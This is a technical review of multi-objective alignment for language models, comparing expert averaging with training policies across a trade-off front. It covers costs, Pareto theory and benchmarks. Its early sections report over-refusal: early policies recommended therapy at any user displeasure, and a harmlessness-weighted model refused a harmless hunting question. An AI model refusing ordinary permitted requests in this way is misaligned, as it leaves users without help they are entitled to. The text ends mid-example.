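# Combining Single-Objective Expert Models Versus Training Policies Along a Trade-off Front

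## The problem of several objectives and the three ways of meeting it

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model for several qualities at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity, when improving one can worsen another. The right balance depends on the user and the product. For example, the developer of a children's tutor would choose a different balance from the developer of a tool for security researchers. One strategy is to train a specialist model for each quality and then combine the specialists. Another is to train directly for many different balances, using either a separate model for each balance or one model that takes the desired balance as an input. Both strategies build on the same training methods.

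### From human judgements to a trained policy

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response.

Training needs a score for responses, and people are better at comparing two answers than at grading one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore had crowdworkers choose between two responses at each step of a conversation. They then trained a reward model, a network that gives a response a single number $r$, so that differences in score predict the choices:

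$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer A.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The scores are only a stand-in for human judgement. When Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on each half of their data and used only one of the two for training policies, the two models' scores agreed early on and later drifted apart, with the training model giving the higher marks. A common brake is the KL penalty, which changes the reward to

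$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities have moved (zero if they have not). The penalty's strength $\lambda$ varies widely in practice. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary, while Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used 0.2. The two values are not directly comparable because reward scales differ between projects, but a strong penalty leaves a specialist less room to specialise.

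### How one prompt divides helpfulness from harmlessness

Lee and colleagues trained a model to follow a stated balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, then asked it, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the answer lists deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and bear, and adds that hunting is an exciting way to spend time outdoors. At equal weights, the answer still lists animals but includes advice to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, the whole answer is "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

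Bai and colleagues point out that a model can probably score very well on harmlessness for hostile prompts by flatly refusing, since it only has to recognise a harmful request. Some of their early policies went too far and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This happened partly because crowdworkers trying to provoke the model picked the *more* harmful response at each turn, so the comparisons contained plenty of behaviour to avoid and few examples of a good, careful reply. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

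The conflict also shows up in reward models. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other, which means that they tended to rank the pairs backwards. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned to judge both qualities, and larger models handled the combination better. How much the two qualities conflict depends on the prompts. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) confirms that joint training creates tension, but it also reports that reward models trained for harmlessness beat those trained for helpfulness on adversarial helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that look useful but are misleading or imprecise.

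### Weights, dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose there are $M$ objectives, each with its own reward function. A policy then has $M$ average rewards, $J_1, \dots, J_M$, in place of one. A preference vector $w$ is a list of non-negative weights that sum to 1 and say how much each objective counts. It turns the list of rewards into a single number, the weighted sum:

$$J_w(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + \dots + w_M J_M(\pi)$$

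Weighted-sum training is ordinary RLHF on this combined reward. The weights give imprecise control over the results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that doubling the weight on an objective need not double the result on it, because the relation between the two can be far from linear. An objective whose scores span a wider range will also dominate the sum unless someone rescales it.

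Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Suppose three policies have average rewards of (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) on two objectives. None dominates another, because switching between any two raises one reward and lowers the other. A fourth policy at (1,1) is dominated by all three, so nobody has a reason to choose it. The Pareto front is the set of achievable reward combinations that no other achievable combination dominates. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, because a better algorithm or better data might achieve better trade-offs. The fronts researchers plot show the best trade-offs that a particular training procedure reached.

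A weighted sum can miss parts of the front. If the middle policy scored (1.8,1.8) instead of (2,2), the other two would still not dominate it. But for any choice of weights, at least one of them would have a weighted sum of 2 or more, against 1.8 for the middle policy, so even perfect weighted-sum training would never select it. Hayes and colleagues note that, in theory, choosing at random between the two outer policies gets round this, because it gives (2,2) on average. They also note that patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and a chatbot's user might likewise object to a random choice between a full answer and a refusal.

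### Hypervolume: scoring a whole front

Each method produces a set of points, and researchers usually compare these sets by hypervolume, the size of the region that a set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, each policy defines a rectangle between the reference point and its own rewards, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, with overlaps counted once.

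For the points (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) with reference point (0,0), the region divides into three vertical strips of width 1 and heights 3, 2 and 1, so its area is 6. Adding the dominated policy at (1,1) doesn't change the area. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) attributes the measure's wide acceptance largely to the fact that a set of points always scores strictly higher than any set it dominates, a property that only hypervolume-based measures have.

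Hayes and colleagues warn that hypervolume rewards extreme points generously, whether or not they are useful. In the example, a new policy at (6, 0.5) would add 1.5 to the area, while one at (2.5, 1.5), in the middle where many users might want to be, would add only 0.25. The choice of reference point can also change which set scores higher. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a case in which one set leads another by 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails it by 48 to 49 with another. Research groups use different reference points. Lee and colleagues place theirs slightly below the worst result of any method in the comparison, whereas *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) fixes it at −0.1 on every objective. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a narrow lead within one paper deserves some suspicion.

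### Three families of methods

The simplest way to handle several objectives is to train one compromise policy. The developer fixes the weights, trains once and deploys the result, which is enough when the balance is known and stable. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a traveller, who needs only one plan if the budget is set but a range of plans if still undecided between time and money. Hayes and colleagues object that, in practice, engineers guess the weights, look at the behaviour and adjust. The engineers therefore make a choice that belongs to the people affected, and they make it without seeing most of the alternatives. If preferences change, the policy has to be retrained.

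Multi-policy training produces policies for many points on the front. One way is to train a separate model for each preference vector, which requires a training run for every trade-off. Another is to train a conditioned model, a single network that takes the preference vector as an input. Lee and colleagues write the vector's weights into the prompt in plain English ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), draw new weights for each training prompt, and reward the response according to those weights. Both methods optimise intermediate trade-offs directly during training.

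The remaining family trains one expert per objective, each on that objective alone, and combines them later. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages the experts' parameters. Other options are to mix their next-token probabilities during generation or to train a student model to imitate them (distillation). Averaging and mixing let a user choose the trade-off after training, which is a large part of the approach's appeal. However, no training run targets the middle of the front, so the approach works only if the combined policy is close to the one that direct training would have found with the same weighting of the objectives. Whether it is close has to be tested empirically.

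The names for these families are inconsistent across papers. Hayes and colleagues divide methods into single-policy and multi-policy, and they count a network conditioned on preferences as single-policy because there is only one network. Rame and colleagues call their averaged experts a multi-policy strategy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a third class, meta-policy, for methods that train a few policies and then combine them, and *Evolutionary Soups* puts averaged experts in that class. *One Model for All* (2026) separates a "single steerable policy" from "ensemble and multi-model methods", which places averaged experts in the same class as training one model per preference. Classifying a method by what it trains and what a user can still change afterwards is safer than relying on its label.

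### Experts for domains and experts for rewards

"Expert" is also ambiguous. In a mixture-of-experts network, it means a block inside one model. In work on combining models, it means either a whole model or a small set of weights (an adapter) added to a shared base model, and even then the term covers two different situations.

When experts belong to different domains, such as mathematics and programming, each prompt has only one relevant expert. A single model could in principle match the mathematics expert on mathematics and the programming expert on code, although limited capacity or interference during training might prevent this.

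Experts may instead be trained on different rewards that apply to the same prompt. On the hunting question, a helpfulness expert lists animals and a harmlessness expert refuses. No response does both, so any combined model has to give up some helpfulness or some harmlessness.

The difference affects how to read retained gain, a common measure of success. Retained gain is the share of an expert's improvement over the starting model that the combined model keeps. If the starting model scores 40 on some test, the expert 60 and the combined model 55, the retained gain is 75%. Retaining 100% in every domain is a reasonable target for domain experts, but when two experts' rewards conflict, 100% on both is out of reach, and a fair comparison measures how close the combined model comes to the front.

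Evidence from Bai and colleagues fits this distinction, at least for reward models. Summarisation is close to a separate domain, and adding summarisation data to their helpfulness and harmlessness data did not reduce the reward model's accuracy on either task. The tension they found was between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The recurring test tasks

Three datasets appear repeatedly in this research. One is HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworker conversations from Bai and colleagues. It has a helpfulness part, in which people asked for assistance, and a harmlessness part, in which they tried to provoke bad behaviour. Each comparison covers only one of these qualities, so the raw data resemble two separate domains. Experimenters create the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training a reward model on each part and scoring every response with both.

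BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) captures conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness because annotators ranked the same responses separately for each. The dataset holds 333,963 question-and-answer pairs, labelled across 14 categories of harm, and 361,903 comparisons for each quality. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a sister project, gives an example where the rankings diverge. For a question about how to become a serial killer, the fuller answer ranks higher on helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. The labels are noisy, with annotators agreeing with one another on about 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones, where random choice would give 50%.

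In the Reddit TL;DR task, a model summarises forum posts. Lee and colleagues scored the summaries for quality and for faithfulness to the post, and found that the scores from their two reward models were almost independent. There is therefore little trade-off between these objectives, so a good result on this pair is weak evidence of how well a method handles objectives that conflict.

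## What it costs to train a policy for every trade-off

The direct way to cover a trade-off front is to train a separate policy for every balance of objectives someone might want. Papers on language models usually call this multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), though it is ordinary weighted-sum training repeated many times. The developer fixes a preference vector $w$, say 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, trains a policy on the weighted sum of the rewards, and stores it under $w$. Each new vector requires another run from the same initial model. At deployment, each user gets the stored model whose vector is closest to their own preference.

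MORLHF trains each model for exactly the trade-off it will serve, so researchers treat it as the reference that methods using less compute have to match. Lee and colleagues call it an oracle. Its drawback is that each additional trade-off requires another training run.

### Counting the runs

Suppose the weights come in steps of $1/H$. Each weight is then $k_i/H$, where the $k_i$ are whole numbers that add up to $H$. Picking a preference vector amounts to sharing $H$ identical units among $M$ objectives. Lay the units in a row and place $M-1$ dividers among them, so that each objective receives the units between two dividers. The row has $H+M-1$ places, and choosing which of them hold dividers settles the vector. The number of runs is therefore

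$$N = \binom{H+M-1}{M-1}$$

With steps of 0.1 ($H=10$), this gives 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the numbers to 21, 231 and 1,771. Training one expert per objective takes $M$ runs, however finely users can set their preferences.

Adding an objective later also takes fewer runs with experts. If a developer has trained 11 policies to cover two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1, adding a third objective takes 55 more runs, because the existing policies cover only the weightings that give the new objective zero weight. A developer who combines experts needs only one more run, to train an expert on the new objective.

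### GPU hours, storage and serving

Lee and colleagues measured the resources each method needed for training on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. All the methods fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA adapters and used the same ready-made reward models. Besides MORLHF and rewarded soups, they tested Bone Soups, which averages experts trained on mixed rewards, and three conditioned models: Rewards-in-Context, Panacea and their own MAESTRO, which concentrates training on the preferences on which it performs worst.

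| Method | What it trains | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | 11 policies, one per preference vector | 101.94 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 experts | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 2 experts on mixed rewards | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 conditioned model | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 1 conditioned model | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 1 conditioned model | 8.95 |

MORLHF and rewarded soups both take about 9.27 GPU hours per policy on average. An expert is a policy trained with all the weight on one reward, and training it takes no less compute than training a policy on a mix of rewards. If a product needs only two or three fixed settings, training a policy for each takes no more compute than training the same number of experts, and the policies don't have to be combined afterwards. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea take more compute than two runs because they use extra stages or epochs.

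The figures below for three and four objectives are calculations that assume every run takes 9.27 hours. Nobody in this comparison trained 66 policies. The calculations also leave out the time that additional reward models would take.

| Objectives | MORLHF runs | GPU hours | Expert runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (measured) | 11 | 102 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 3 (calculated) | 66 | about 610 | 3 | about 28 |
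| 4 (calculated) | 286 | about 2,650 | 4 | about 37 |

The runs are independent, so a developer with enough GPUs could finish all of them in a day, but the total GPU time would be the same. A coarser grid would reduce that total. Lee and colleagues evaluated three objectives at only 13 preference vectors, and training a policy directly for each one would take about 120 hours.

The compute required also limits the evidence. Lee and colleagues average results over five random seeds for the other five methods, but they ran MORLHF, the reference method, fewer times because five seeds would have taken about 510 GPU hours for one pair of objectives.

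Storage depends on whether each run saves a full model or only an adapter. A full copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 66 copies need more than 900 GB. An adapter of the rank Lee and colleagues used (64) takes about 67 MB if it modifies two attention matrices per layer, a common choice, so 66 of them fit in 5 GB. With adapters, disk space is a minor concern compared with training.

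When each trade-off has its own policy, each request passes through a single model, so generation is about as fast as usual, whereas mixing experts' outputs requires a pass through all $M$ models for every token. But the server has to keep many adapters available and group requests by adapter, and the developer has to retrain the whole grid whenever the base model or a reward model changes.

### Choosing weights so that fewer runs are enough

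Training policies on an evenly spaced grid of weights wastes runs. Lee and colleagues cite a result from 1990s engineering optimisation that evenly spaced weights give very unevenly spaced points on the front. Hayes and colleagues note that a naive sweep may learn the same policy several times. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, a field much older than language-model alignment, therefore looked for the smallest sufficient set of policies.

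Hayes and colleagues define a coverage set as one that contains a best policy for every utility function a user might have, where a utility function turns a list of rewards into one measure of satisfaction. If every user's utility is a weighted sum, a *convex coverage set* is enough, which contains at least one policy with the highest weighted sum for each weighting $w$. Of the three policies with rewards (1,3), (1.8,1.8) and (3,1), the two outer ones form a convex coverage set, because at every $w$ one of them is best. Two training runs would therefore serve all users with linear preferences.

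*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines the convex coverage set as finite, and a finite one exists whenever there are finitely many deterministic policies. This helps little with a language model, which has so many possible responses that its front is closer to a smooth curve. A developer therefore has to accept policies that are nearly best, which can still greatly reduce the number to train. If the front were a quarter circle, six well-placed policies would keep every user within 1% of the best weighted sum.

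Optimistic linear support, an algorithm developed by Diederik Roijers and colleagues, uses the results of earlier runs to choose the weight for the next one. Suppose that training with all the weight on objective 1 gives a policy with rewards (3,1), and training with all the weight on objective 2 gives (1,3). If $w$ is the weight on objective 1, the policies' weighted sums are $1+2w$ and $3-2w$. The two lines cross at $w=0.5$, where both equal 2. This value of $w$ is called a *corner weight*, and the algorithm uses it to train the next policy.

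The best achievable weighted sum is a convex function of $w$, since it is the maximum of many straight lines. Between neighbouring corners, the best weighted sum from the policies found so far is a single straight line. The shortfall is the difference between the two, so it is also convex on that interval and is largest at one end. The greatest possible shortfall therefore always lies at a corner.

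Convexity also limits the size of the shortfall. In the example, the best weighted sum is 3 at both ends, so it cannot exceed 3 in the middle, and a new policy can add at most 1 there. Suppose the run at 0.5 produces (2.5,2.5). The new corners are at 0.25 and 0.75, and a further policy could add at most 0.25 at each. A developer can accept that possible loss and stop after three runs, or train at both corners to be certain. If neither run beats 2.5, the developer knows after five runs that three policies are enough for every weight, whereas an even grid would have taken eleven runs.

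The guarantee assumes that each run reaches the true optimum for its weights, which reinforcement learning cannot ensure. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) therefore used the bound only to choose which corner to try next. The paper tested the algorithm with neural networks on two small problems, including a grid game with a trade-off between the value of a treasure and the time a submarine takes to reach it. The algorithm recovered the coverage set with high accuracy, but the accuracy depended heavily on the length of training. With too few episodes, the error was too high to build the set, and 10,000 episodes gave worse results than 4,000. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the same algorithm to switching decisions in electricity networks.

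The method uses nothing specific to games, so it could also be applied to language models. A model's position on the front would be its average scores over a set of test prompts, and any weighted-sum training procedure could supply the runs. The first $M$ runs would be the same single-objective runs that produce experts for averaging. A developer could therefore start with the experts and add intermediate policies only where the possible gain justified another nine GPU hours.

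### Making each run cheaper

Starting each run from a network trained for a similar preference vector also shortens training, though it doesn't reduce the number of runs. Neighbouring preference vectors usually have similar best policies, so Mossalam and colleagues initialised each network from the one trained for the closest earlier vector. Copying the whole network sometimes left the new run stuck in the old policy. Copying everything except the last layer, which they reset at random, worked best.

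*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) removes reinforcement learning from the run altogether. Its method, MODPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy straight from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The starting point is that the best policy for a KL-penalised weighted sum has a known form:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,w \cdot r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

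Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_0$ the initial model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. With two objectives, taking logarithms and comparing responses $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt gives

$$r_1(A)-r_1(B)=\frac{1}{w_1}\left[\lambda\log\frac{\pi_w(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_w(B)}{\pi_0(B)}-w_2\big(r_2(A)-r_2(B)\big)\right]$$

The left side is the difference in scores that predicts which response people prefer on objective 1. The right side contains only the policy's probabilities and a reward model for objective 2. A developer can therefore adjust the policy until the right side predicts the recorded choices, without generating new responses during training. The developer needs to fit the reward models for the remaining objectives only once and can reuse them for every preference vector.

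However, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are part of the training loss, so each preference still needs its own policy, as Lee and colleagues point out. MODPO reduces the compute needed for each run, but the number of runs is still 11, 66 or 286. Its tests also cover at most three objectives and do not include multi-turn dialogue or mathematical reasoning.

### Populations and existing specialists

Evolutionary methods develop a population of policies together, and each policy can suit a different preference. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the policies that extend the front and varies them to produce new ones. Hayes and colleagues consider this a natural fit for finding many policies, and some of the systems they survey combine it with gradient training. But these methods are difficult to scale. Mossalam and colleagues note that evolving neural networks is usually slower than training them with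 gradients, and *Evolutionary Soups*, by Kong and colleagues, describes the computing resources needed to evolve large language models as prohibitive. Kong and colleagues instead freeze the language-model experts and evolve only the small networks that control how the experts are blended.

In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) build a front from existing specialists. They test simulated robots with two objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency. Their method, MAPEX, needs each specialist's policy, the record of situations and actions stored during its training, and its *critics*, which are networks that estimate how much reward will follow an action. Each specialist has a critic for every objective, trained on that specialist's own data because critics are unreliable on behaviour unlike their training data.

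MAPEX looks for a wide gap between neighbouring policies on the current front and sets target weights $w$ that point to its middle. It then draws stored actions from the specialists in proportion to $w$. For each action $a$ in situation $s$, the critic for objective $k$ estimates the advantage $A_k$, meaning how much better $a$ is than what the new policy would do. The new policy learns to imitate the stored actions, with each action counting according to its mixed advantage:

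$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\omega(s,a)\,\lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert^2\Big],\qquad \omega=\min\!\Big(e^{\sum_k w_k A_k(s,a)/\beta},\;\omega_{\max}\Big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much more weight good actions get than poor ones, and $\omega_{\max}$ caps the weight of any single action. The method then adds the trained policy to the front and searches for gaps again.

On a simulated hopping robot, MAPEX needed about 100 new samples of robot experience to match the front quality that MOPDERL, an evolutionary method starting from the same specialists, reached with about 100,000. (The abstract gives MAPEX's sample use as 0.001% of the baselines', but a thousandfold reduction is 0.1%.) These counts exclude the one or two million steps it took to train each specialist. When Thakar and colleagues gave all methods the same total budget, MAPEX did not have the highest hypervolume on any of the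 five robots. It beat MOPDERL on one robot and MORL/D, the other baseline, on another, but on the walking robot it reached less than half of MORL/D's hypervolume.

The method is therefore attractive when the specialists already exist, but it doesn't justify training them. It also cannot produce behaviour that is missing from the specialists' records, and Thakar and colleagues warn that it may fail when specialists behave very differently, such as when one humanoid walks and another crawls. A language model that answers and one that refuses may be a similar case. The sample saving would not carry over directly to language models, because their main expense is GPU time, not the new experience that is scarce for robots, and MAPEX still trains a new network for every gap it fills.

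### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

Most of these methods rely on weighted sums, and no choice of weights selected the policy at (1.8,1.8). Recent papers seem to contradict one another on whether language models have such gaps.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when there are finitely many situations and actions, the expected returns of all stochastic policies form a convex set, a region without dents. Through any point on the region's front, one can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) that leaves the whole region on one side. Every point on the front is therefore optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives, with the weights given by the line's direction. This contradicts what they describe as more than a decade of accepted opinion.

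For a language model, the argument is short. The average reward on a prompt is

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

which is linear in the response probabilities. Averaging the response probabilities of two policies gives another valid policy, and its rewards lie halfway between theirs. That is why the random choice between (1,3) and (3,1) scores (2,2), and if every policy is available, (1.8,1.8) is not on the front at all.

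*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that strictly positive weights always lead to Pareto-optimal policies. The guarantee is weaker for zero weights, and Lee and colleagues note that an objective with zero weight may still have room to improve without making the others worse. Single-objective experts give zero weight to every objective but one, so a harmlessness expert can be less helpful than harmlessness requires, and nothing in its training corrects this.

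Kong and colleagues, however, state that weighted sums may fail to reach large non-convex regions of the front. Both claims can hold because they concern different sets of policies. Lu, Herman and Yu allow every possible policy, while Kong and colleagues choose among blends of a few frozen experts. Blending two networks' internal computations equally is not the same as averaging their response probabilities, so this restricted set may not contain the policy that answers half the time and refuses half the time. Its front can then have non-convex regions. According to Lee and colleagues, weighted sums reach the whole front if the available policies are closed under mixing, a condition they call an idealisation for any single parameterised model.

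It is unclear how large the non-convex dents in the trade-off front are for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Kong and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% on a measure that credits non-convex solutions, but their method also adjusts the blend for each prompt and each layer, so the gain doesn't show the effect of convexity alone. An adapter on a large model has far more freedom than a blend of two experts, which suggests that its dents are smaller.

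Even on a convex front, a sweep over weightings can miss most of the trade-offs if the front has flat stretches. Along the line from (1,3) to (3,1), every weighting except an exact 50:50 selects one of the ends, and at 50:50 all the points tie. A sweep over 11 preference vectors could then return only two distinct policies. Lu and colleagues solve this by adding a strongly concave bonus to the reward, such as one for entropy (the randomness of the policy's choices). The bonus rounds off the flat stretches, so each weighting has a single best point that moves continuously as the weights change. In their robot tests, too strong a bonus lowered the final performance. The KL penalty in RLHF equals an entropy bonus plus a term linear in the probabilities, so it has the same rounding effect and helps MORLHF spread its policies along the front.

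Mixing is also limited because it reaches (2,2) only on average. Hayes and colleagues distinguish users who care about average results over many uses from users who care about each single result. Suppose a user's satisfaction with a response equals its lower score. The mixture of (1,3) and (3,1) gives this user a satisfaction of 1 every time, while a policy whose responses all score (1.8,1.8) gives 1.8, so the convexity of the averages doesn't help this user. This is fairly simple to fix for a language model, since the scores arrive when the response is complete. The developer can apply the utility function to each response's scores and train on the result.

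### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Where dents do matter, the standard alternative to a weighted sum is Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation. Let $z_i^*$ be the highest reward achievable on objective $i$ alone. Together these values form the *ideal point*, which usually no policy reaches. The method looks for the policy whose largest weighted distance from the ideal is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\; w_i\,\big(z_i^*-J_i(\pi)\big)$$

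In the running example, the ideal point is (3,3). At equal weights, the policy at (1.8,1.8) has a weighted shortfall of $0.5\times1.2=0.6$ on both objectives. Each outer policy has a largest weighted shortfall of $0.5\times2=1$, so the middle policy is chosen, although no weighted sum would have chosen it. Changing the weights moves the choice along the front, including the parts that dent inward. With $w=(0.2,0.8)$, the policy at (1,3) is chosen because its largest weighted shortfall is only 0.4.

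Tchebycheff scalarisation makes training harder. The developer first has to estimate the ideal point, which in general takes one single-objective run per objective. At any moment, training targets only the objective that is furthest behind, and the target can switch suddenly. Non-linear functions of total reward also break the additivity that value-based algorithms depend on, as Hayes and colleagues explain, although methods that optimise the policy directly can handle them. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines Tchebycheff weights with an actor-critic algorithm, in which a critic's estimates guide the policy. These methods don't reduce the number of runs, since each weight vector still produces one policy.

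### Gradient methods that settle on one point

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, do without a preference vector. Their method, PAMA, builds on an older idea for combining the gradients of several training losses $L_i$, where a gradient shows how a small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ changes the loss. The older method finds the non-negative coefficients $c_i$, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

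$$\min_{c}\;\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)\Big\rVert^2$$

If the minimum is above zero, a small step against the combined gradient improves every objective. If it is zero, no small step improves all of them to first order, and the model is at a *Pareto-stationary* point. The calculation takes on the order of $n^2d$ operations for $n$ objectives and $d$ parameters, or about $10^{12}$ for ten objectives and ten billion parameters.

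PAMA replaces the gradients in this problem with the objectives' advantages, which are single numbers, and this reduces the computation to about $n$ operations. It also sets negative advantages to zero. The solution is then the smallest of the resulting values, so the training signal vanishes if any objective's original advantage is zero or negative. He and Maghsudi used PAMA to train models of up to seven billion parameters on a single GPU, with computation comparable to that of ordinary single-objective training.

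With a 125-million-parameter model and rewards for positive sentiment and length, PAMA scored higher than weighted-sum training on both objectives. He and Maghsudi attribute this to the fixed weights, but a policy that maximises a positively weighted sum cannot score lower than another policy on both objectives. Either the weighted-sum run stopped short of its optimum, or the KL penalty constrained it more than it constrained PAMA. The result is therefore evidence about training stability rather than about what weighted sums can achieve.

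PAMA guarantees only Pareto stationarity. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a necessary condition for Pareto optimality, which researchers adopt because finding a Pareto-optimal point is computationally intractable in general. A better policy may therefore exist further away. PAMA also returns only one policy, and its place on the front depends on the initial model and the course of training, so neither the developer nor the user chooses the balance between objectives.

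## Averaging the weights of single-objective experts

To make a rewarded soup, Rame and colleagues start from a single instruction-following model and fine-tune it once per reward, with the same algorithm and settings each time. The $M$ runs give experts with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. When a user supplies a preference vector $w$, the developer averages the experts parameter by parameter:

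$$\theta(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\theta_i$$

The averaged model has the size and speed of a single expert, and computing it takes no training, but the server needs a separate set of weights for each preference in use. The averaging coefficients, written $\lambda$ below, need not equal $w$. A developer can try several values of $\lambda$ on validation prompts and keep the one with the highest weighted reward for the user.

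Averaging the weights of two experts could produce a model that is worse than both of them on every objective, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

### Random choice as the baseline

Rame and colleagues state the property that the method needs as a working hypothesis. If $J_k(\theta)$ is the average reward of a model on objective $k$, then for every objective and every set of non-negative coefficients that sum to 1,

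$$J_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i \lambda_i J_k(\theta_i)$$

They call this linear mode connectivity. The right-hand side is the average reward on objective $k$ when the server keeps all the experts and sends each request to one of them at random, choosing expert $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. With two experts, changing the probabilities moves the result along the straight line between the experts' rewards. Under the hypothesis, averaging the weights therefore does at least as well as picking an expert at random.

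That is a low bar, because random choice works for any set of experts, whatever their architecture, and runs only one model per request. An averaged model that falls below the line is worth using only if users value consistent answers enough to accept the lower reward.

The usual definition of linear mode connectivity is weaker still. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines two models as connected if no point on the straight line between them has a loss noticeably above that of the *worse* endpoint. Experts for different rewards would meet this definition too easily, because a harmlessness expert may be very unhelpful and almost any average would be more helpful than that. A report of "no barrier" between two experts may therefore mean less than it seems to.

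When prompts belong to different domains, sending each one to the right expert is a better simple alternative to merging than choosing an expert at random. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) interpolates between pairs of adapters trained on different tasks. The pairs look connected when the loss is measured on a mixture of both tasks, but routing each input to the right expert still gives better results than merging.

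Rame and colleagues also propose a much stronger hypothesis, that the averages cover the whole Pareto front. They test it by comparing the averages with models produced by weighted-sum training from the same starting model, with the same data and algorithm.

### The original language experiments

The language experiments from 2023 used LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset to follow instructions. Rame and colleagues trained adapters with PPO, then the standard algorithm for RLHF, for one or two passes over the data. Responses were only 16 to 32 tokens long. The text experiments took about 4,000 GPU hours.

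For summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. The remaining tasks were answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a general assistant. In these tasks, the reward models all scored answers for adequacy and differed only in architecture and training. None of these pairs conflicts as sharply as helpfulness and harmlessness.

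On every task with two rewards, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the experts. Their curve also passed through the point reached by weighted-sum training at equal weights. For the two summarisation tasks, Rame and colleagues trained a series of weighted-sum policies and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On Reuters, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for the series; on Reddit, it was 1.176 and 1.186. Each method did slightly better on one task, but averaging needed only two training runs.

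The intermediate models wrote coherent text. Given a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi hunting supposed vampires, the completeness expert included so much detail that its summary reached the length limit mid-sentence. The faithfulness expert wrote only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." A model with 40% of the weight on the faithfulness expert finished its sentence and included the death toll and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy.

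These results showed that averaging weights can work after reinforcement learning. They are weak evidence that averaging matches direct training when rewards conflict, because the rewards tested were fairly compatible and only two tasks had a full front for comparison.

### When averaging is exact and when it loses

A model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, is enough to see where the loss comes from. Let the rewards be

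$$J_1=-(x^2+4y^2),\qquad J_2=-\big(4(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2\big)$$

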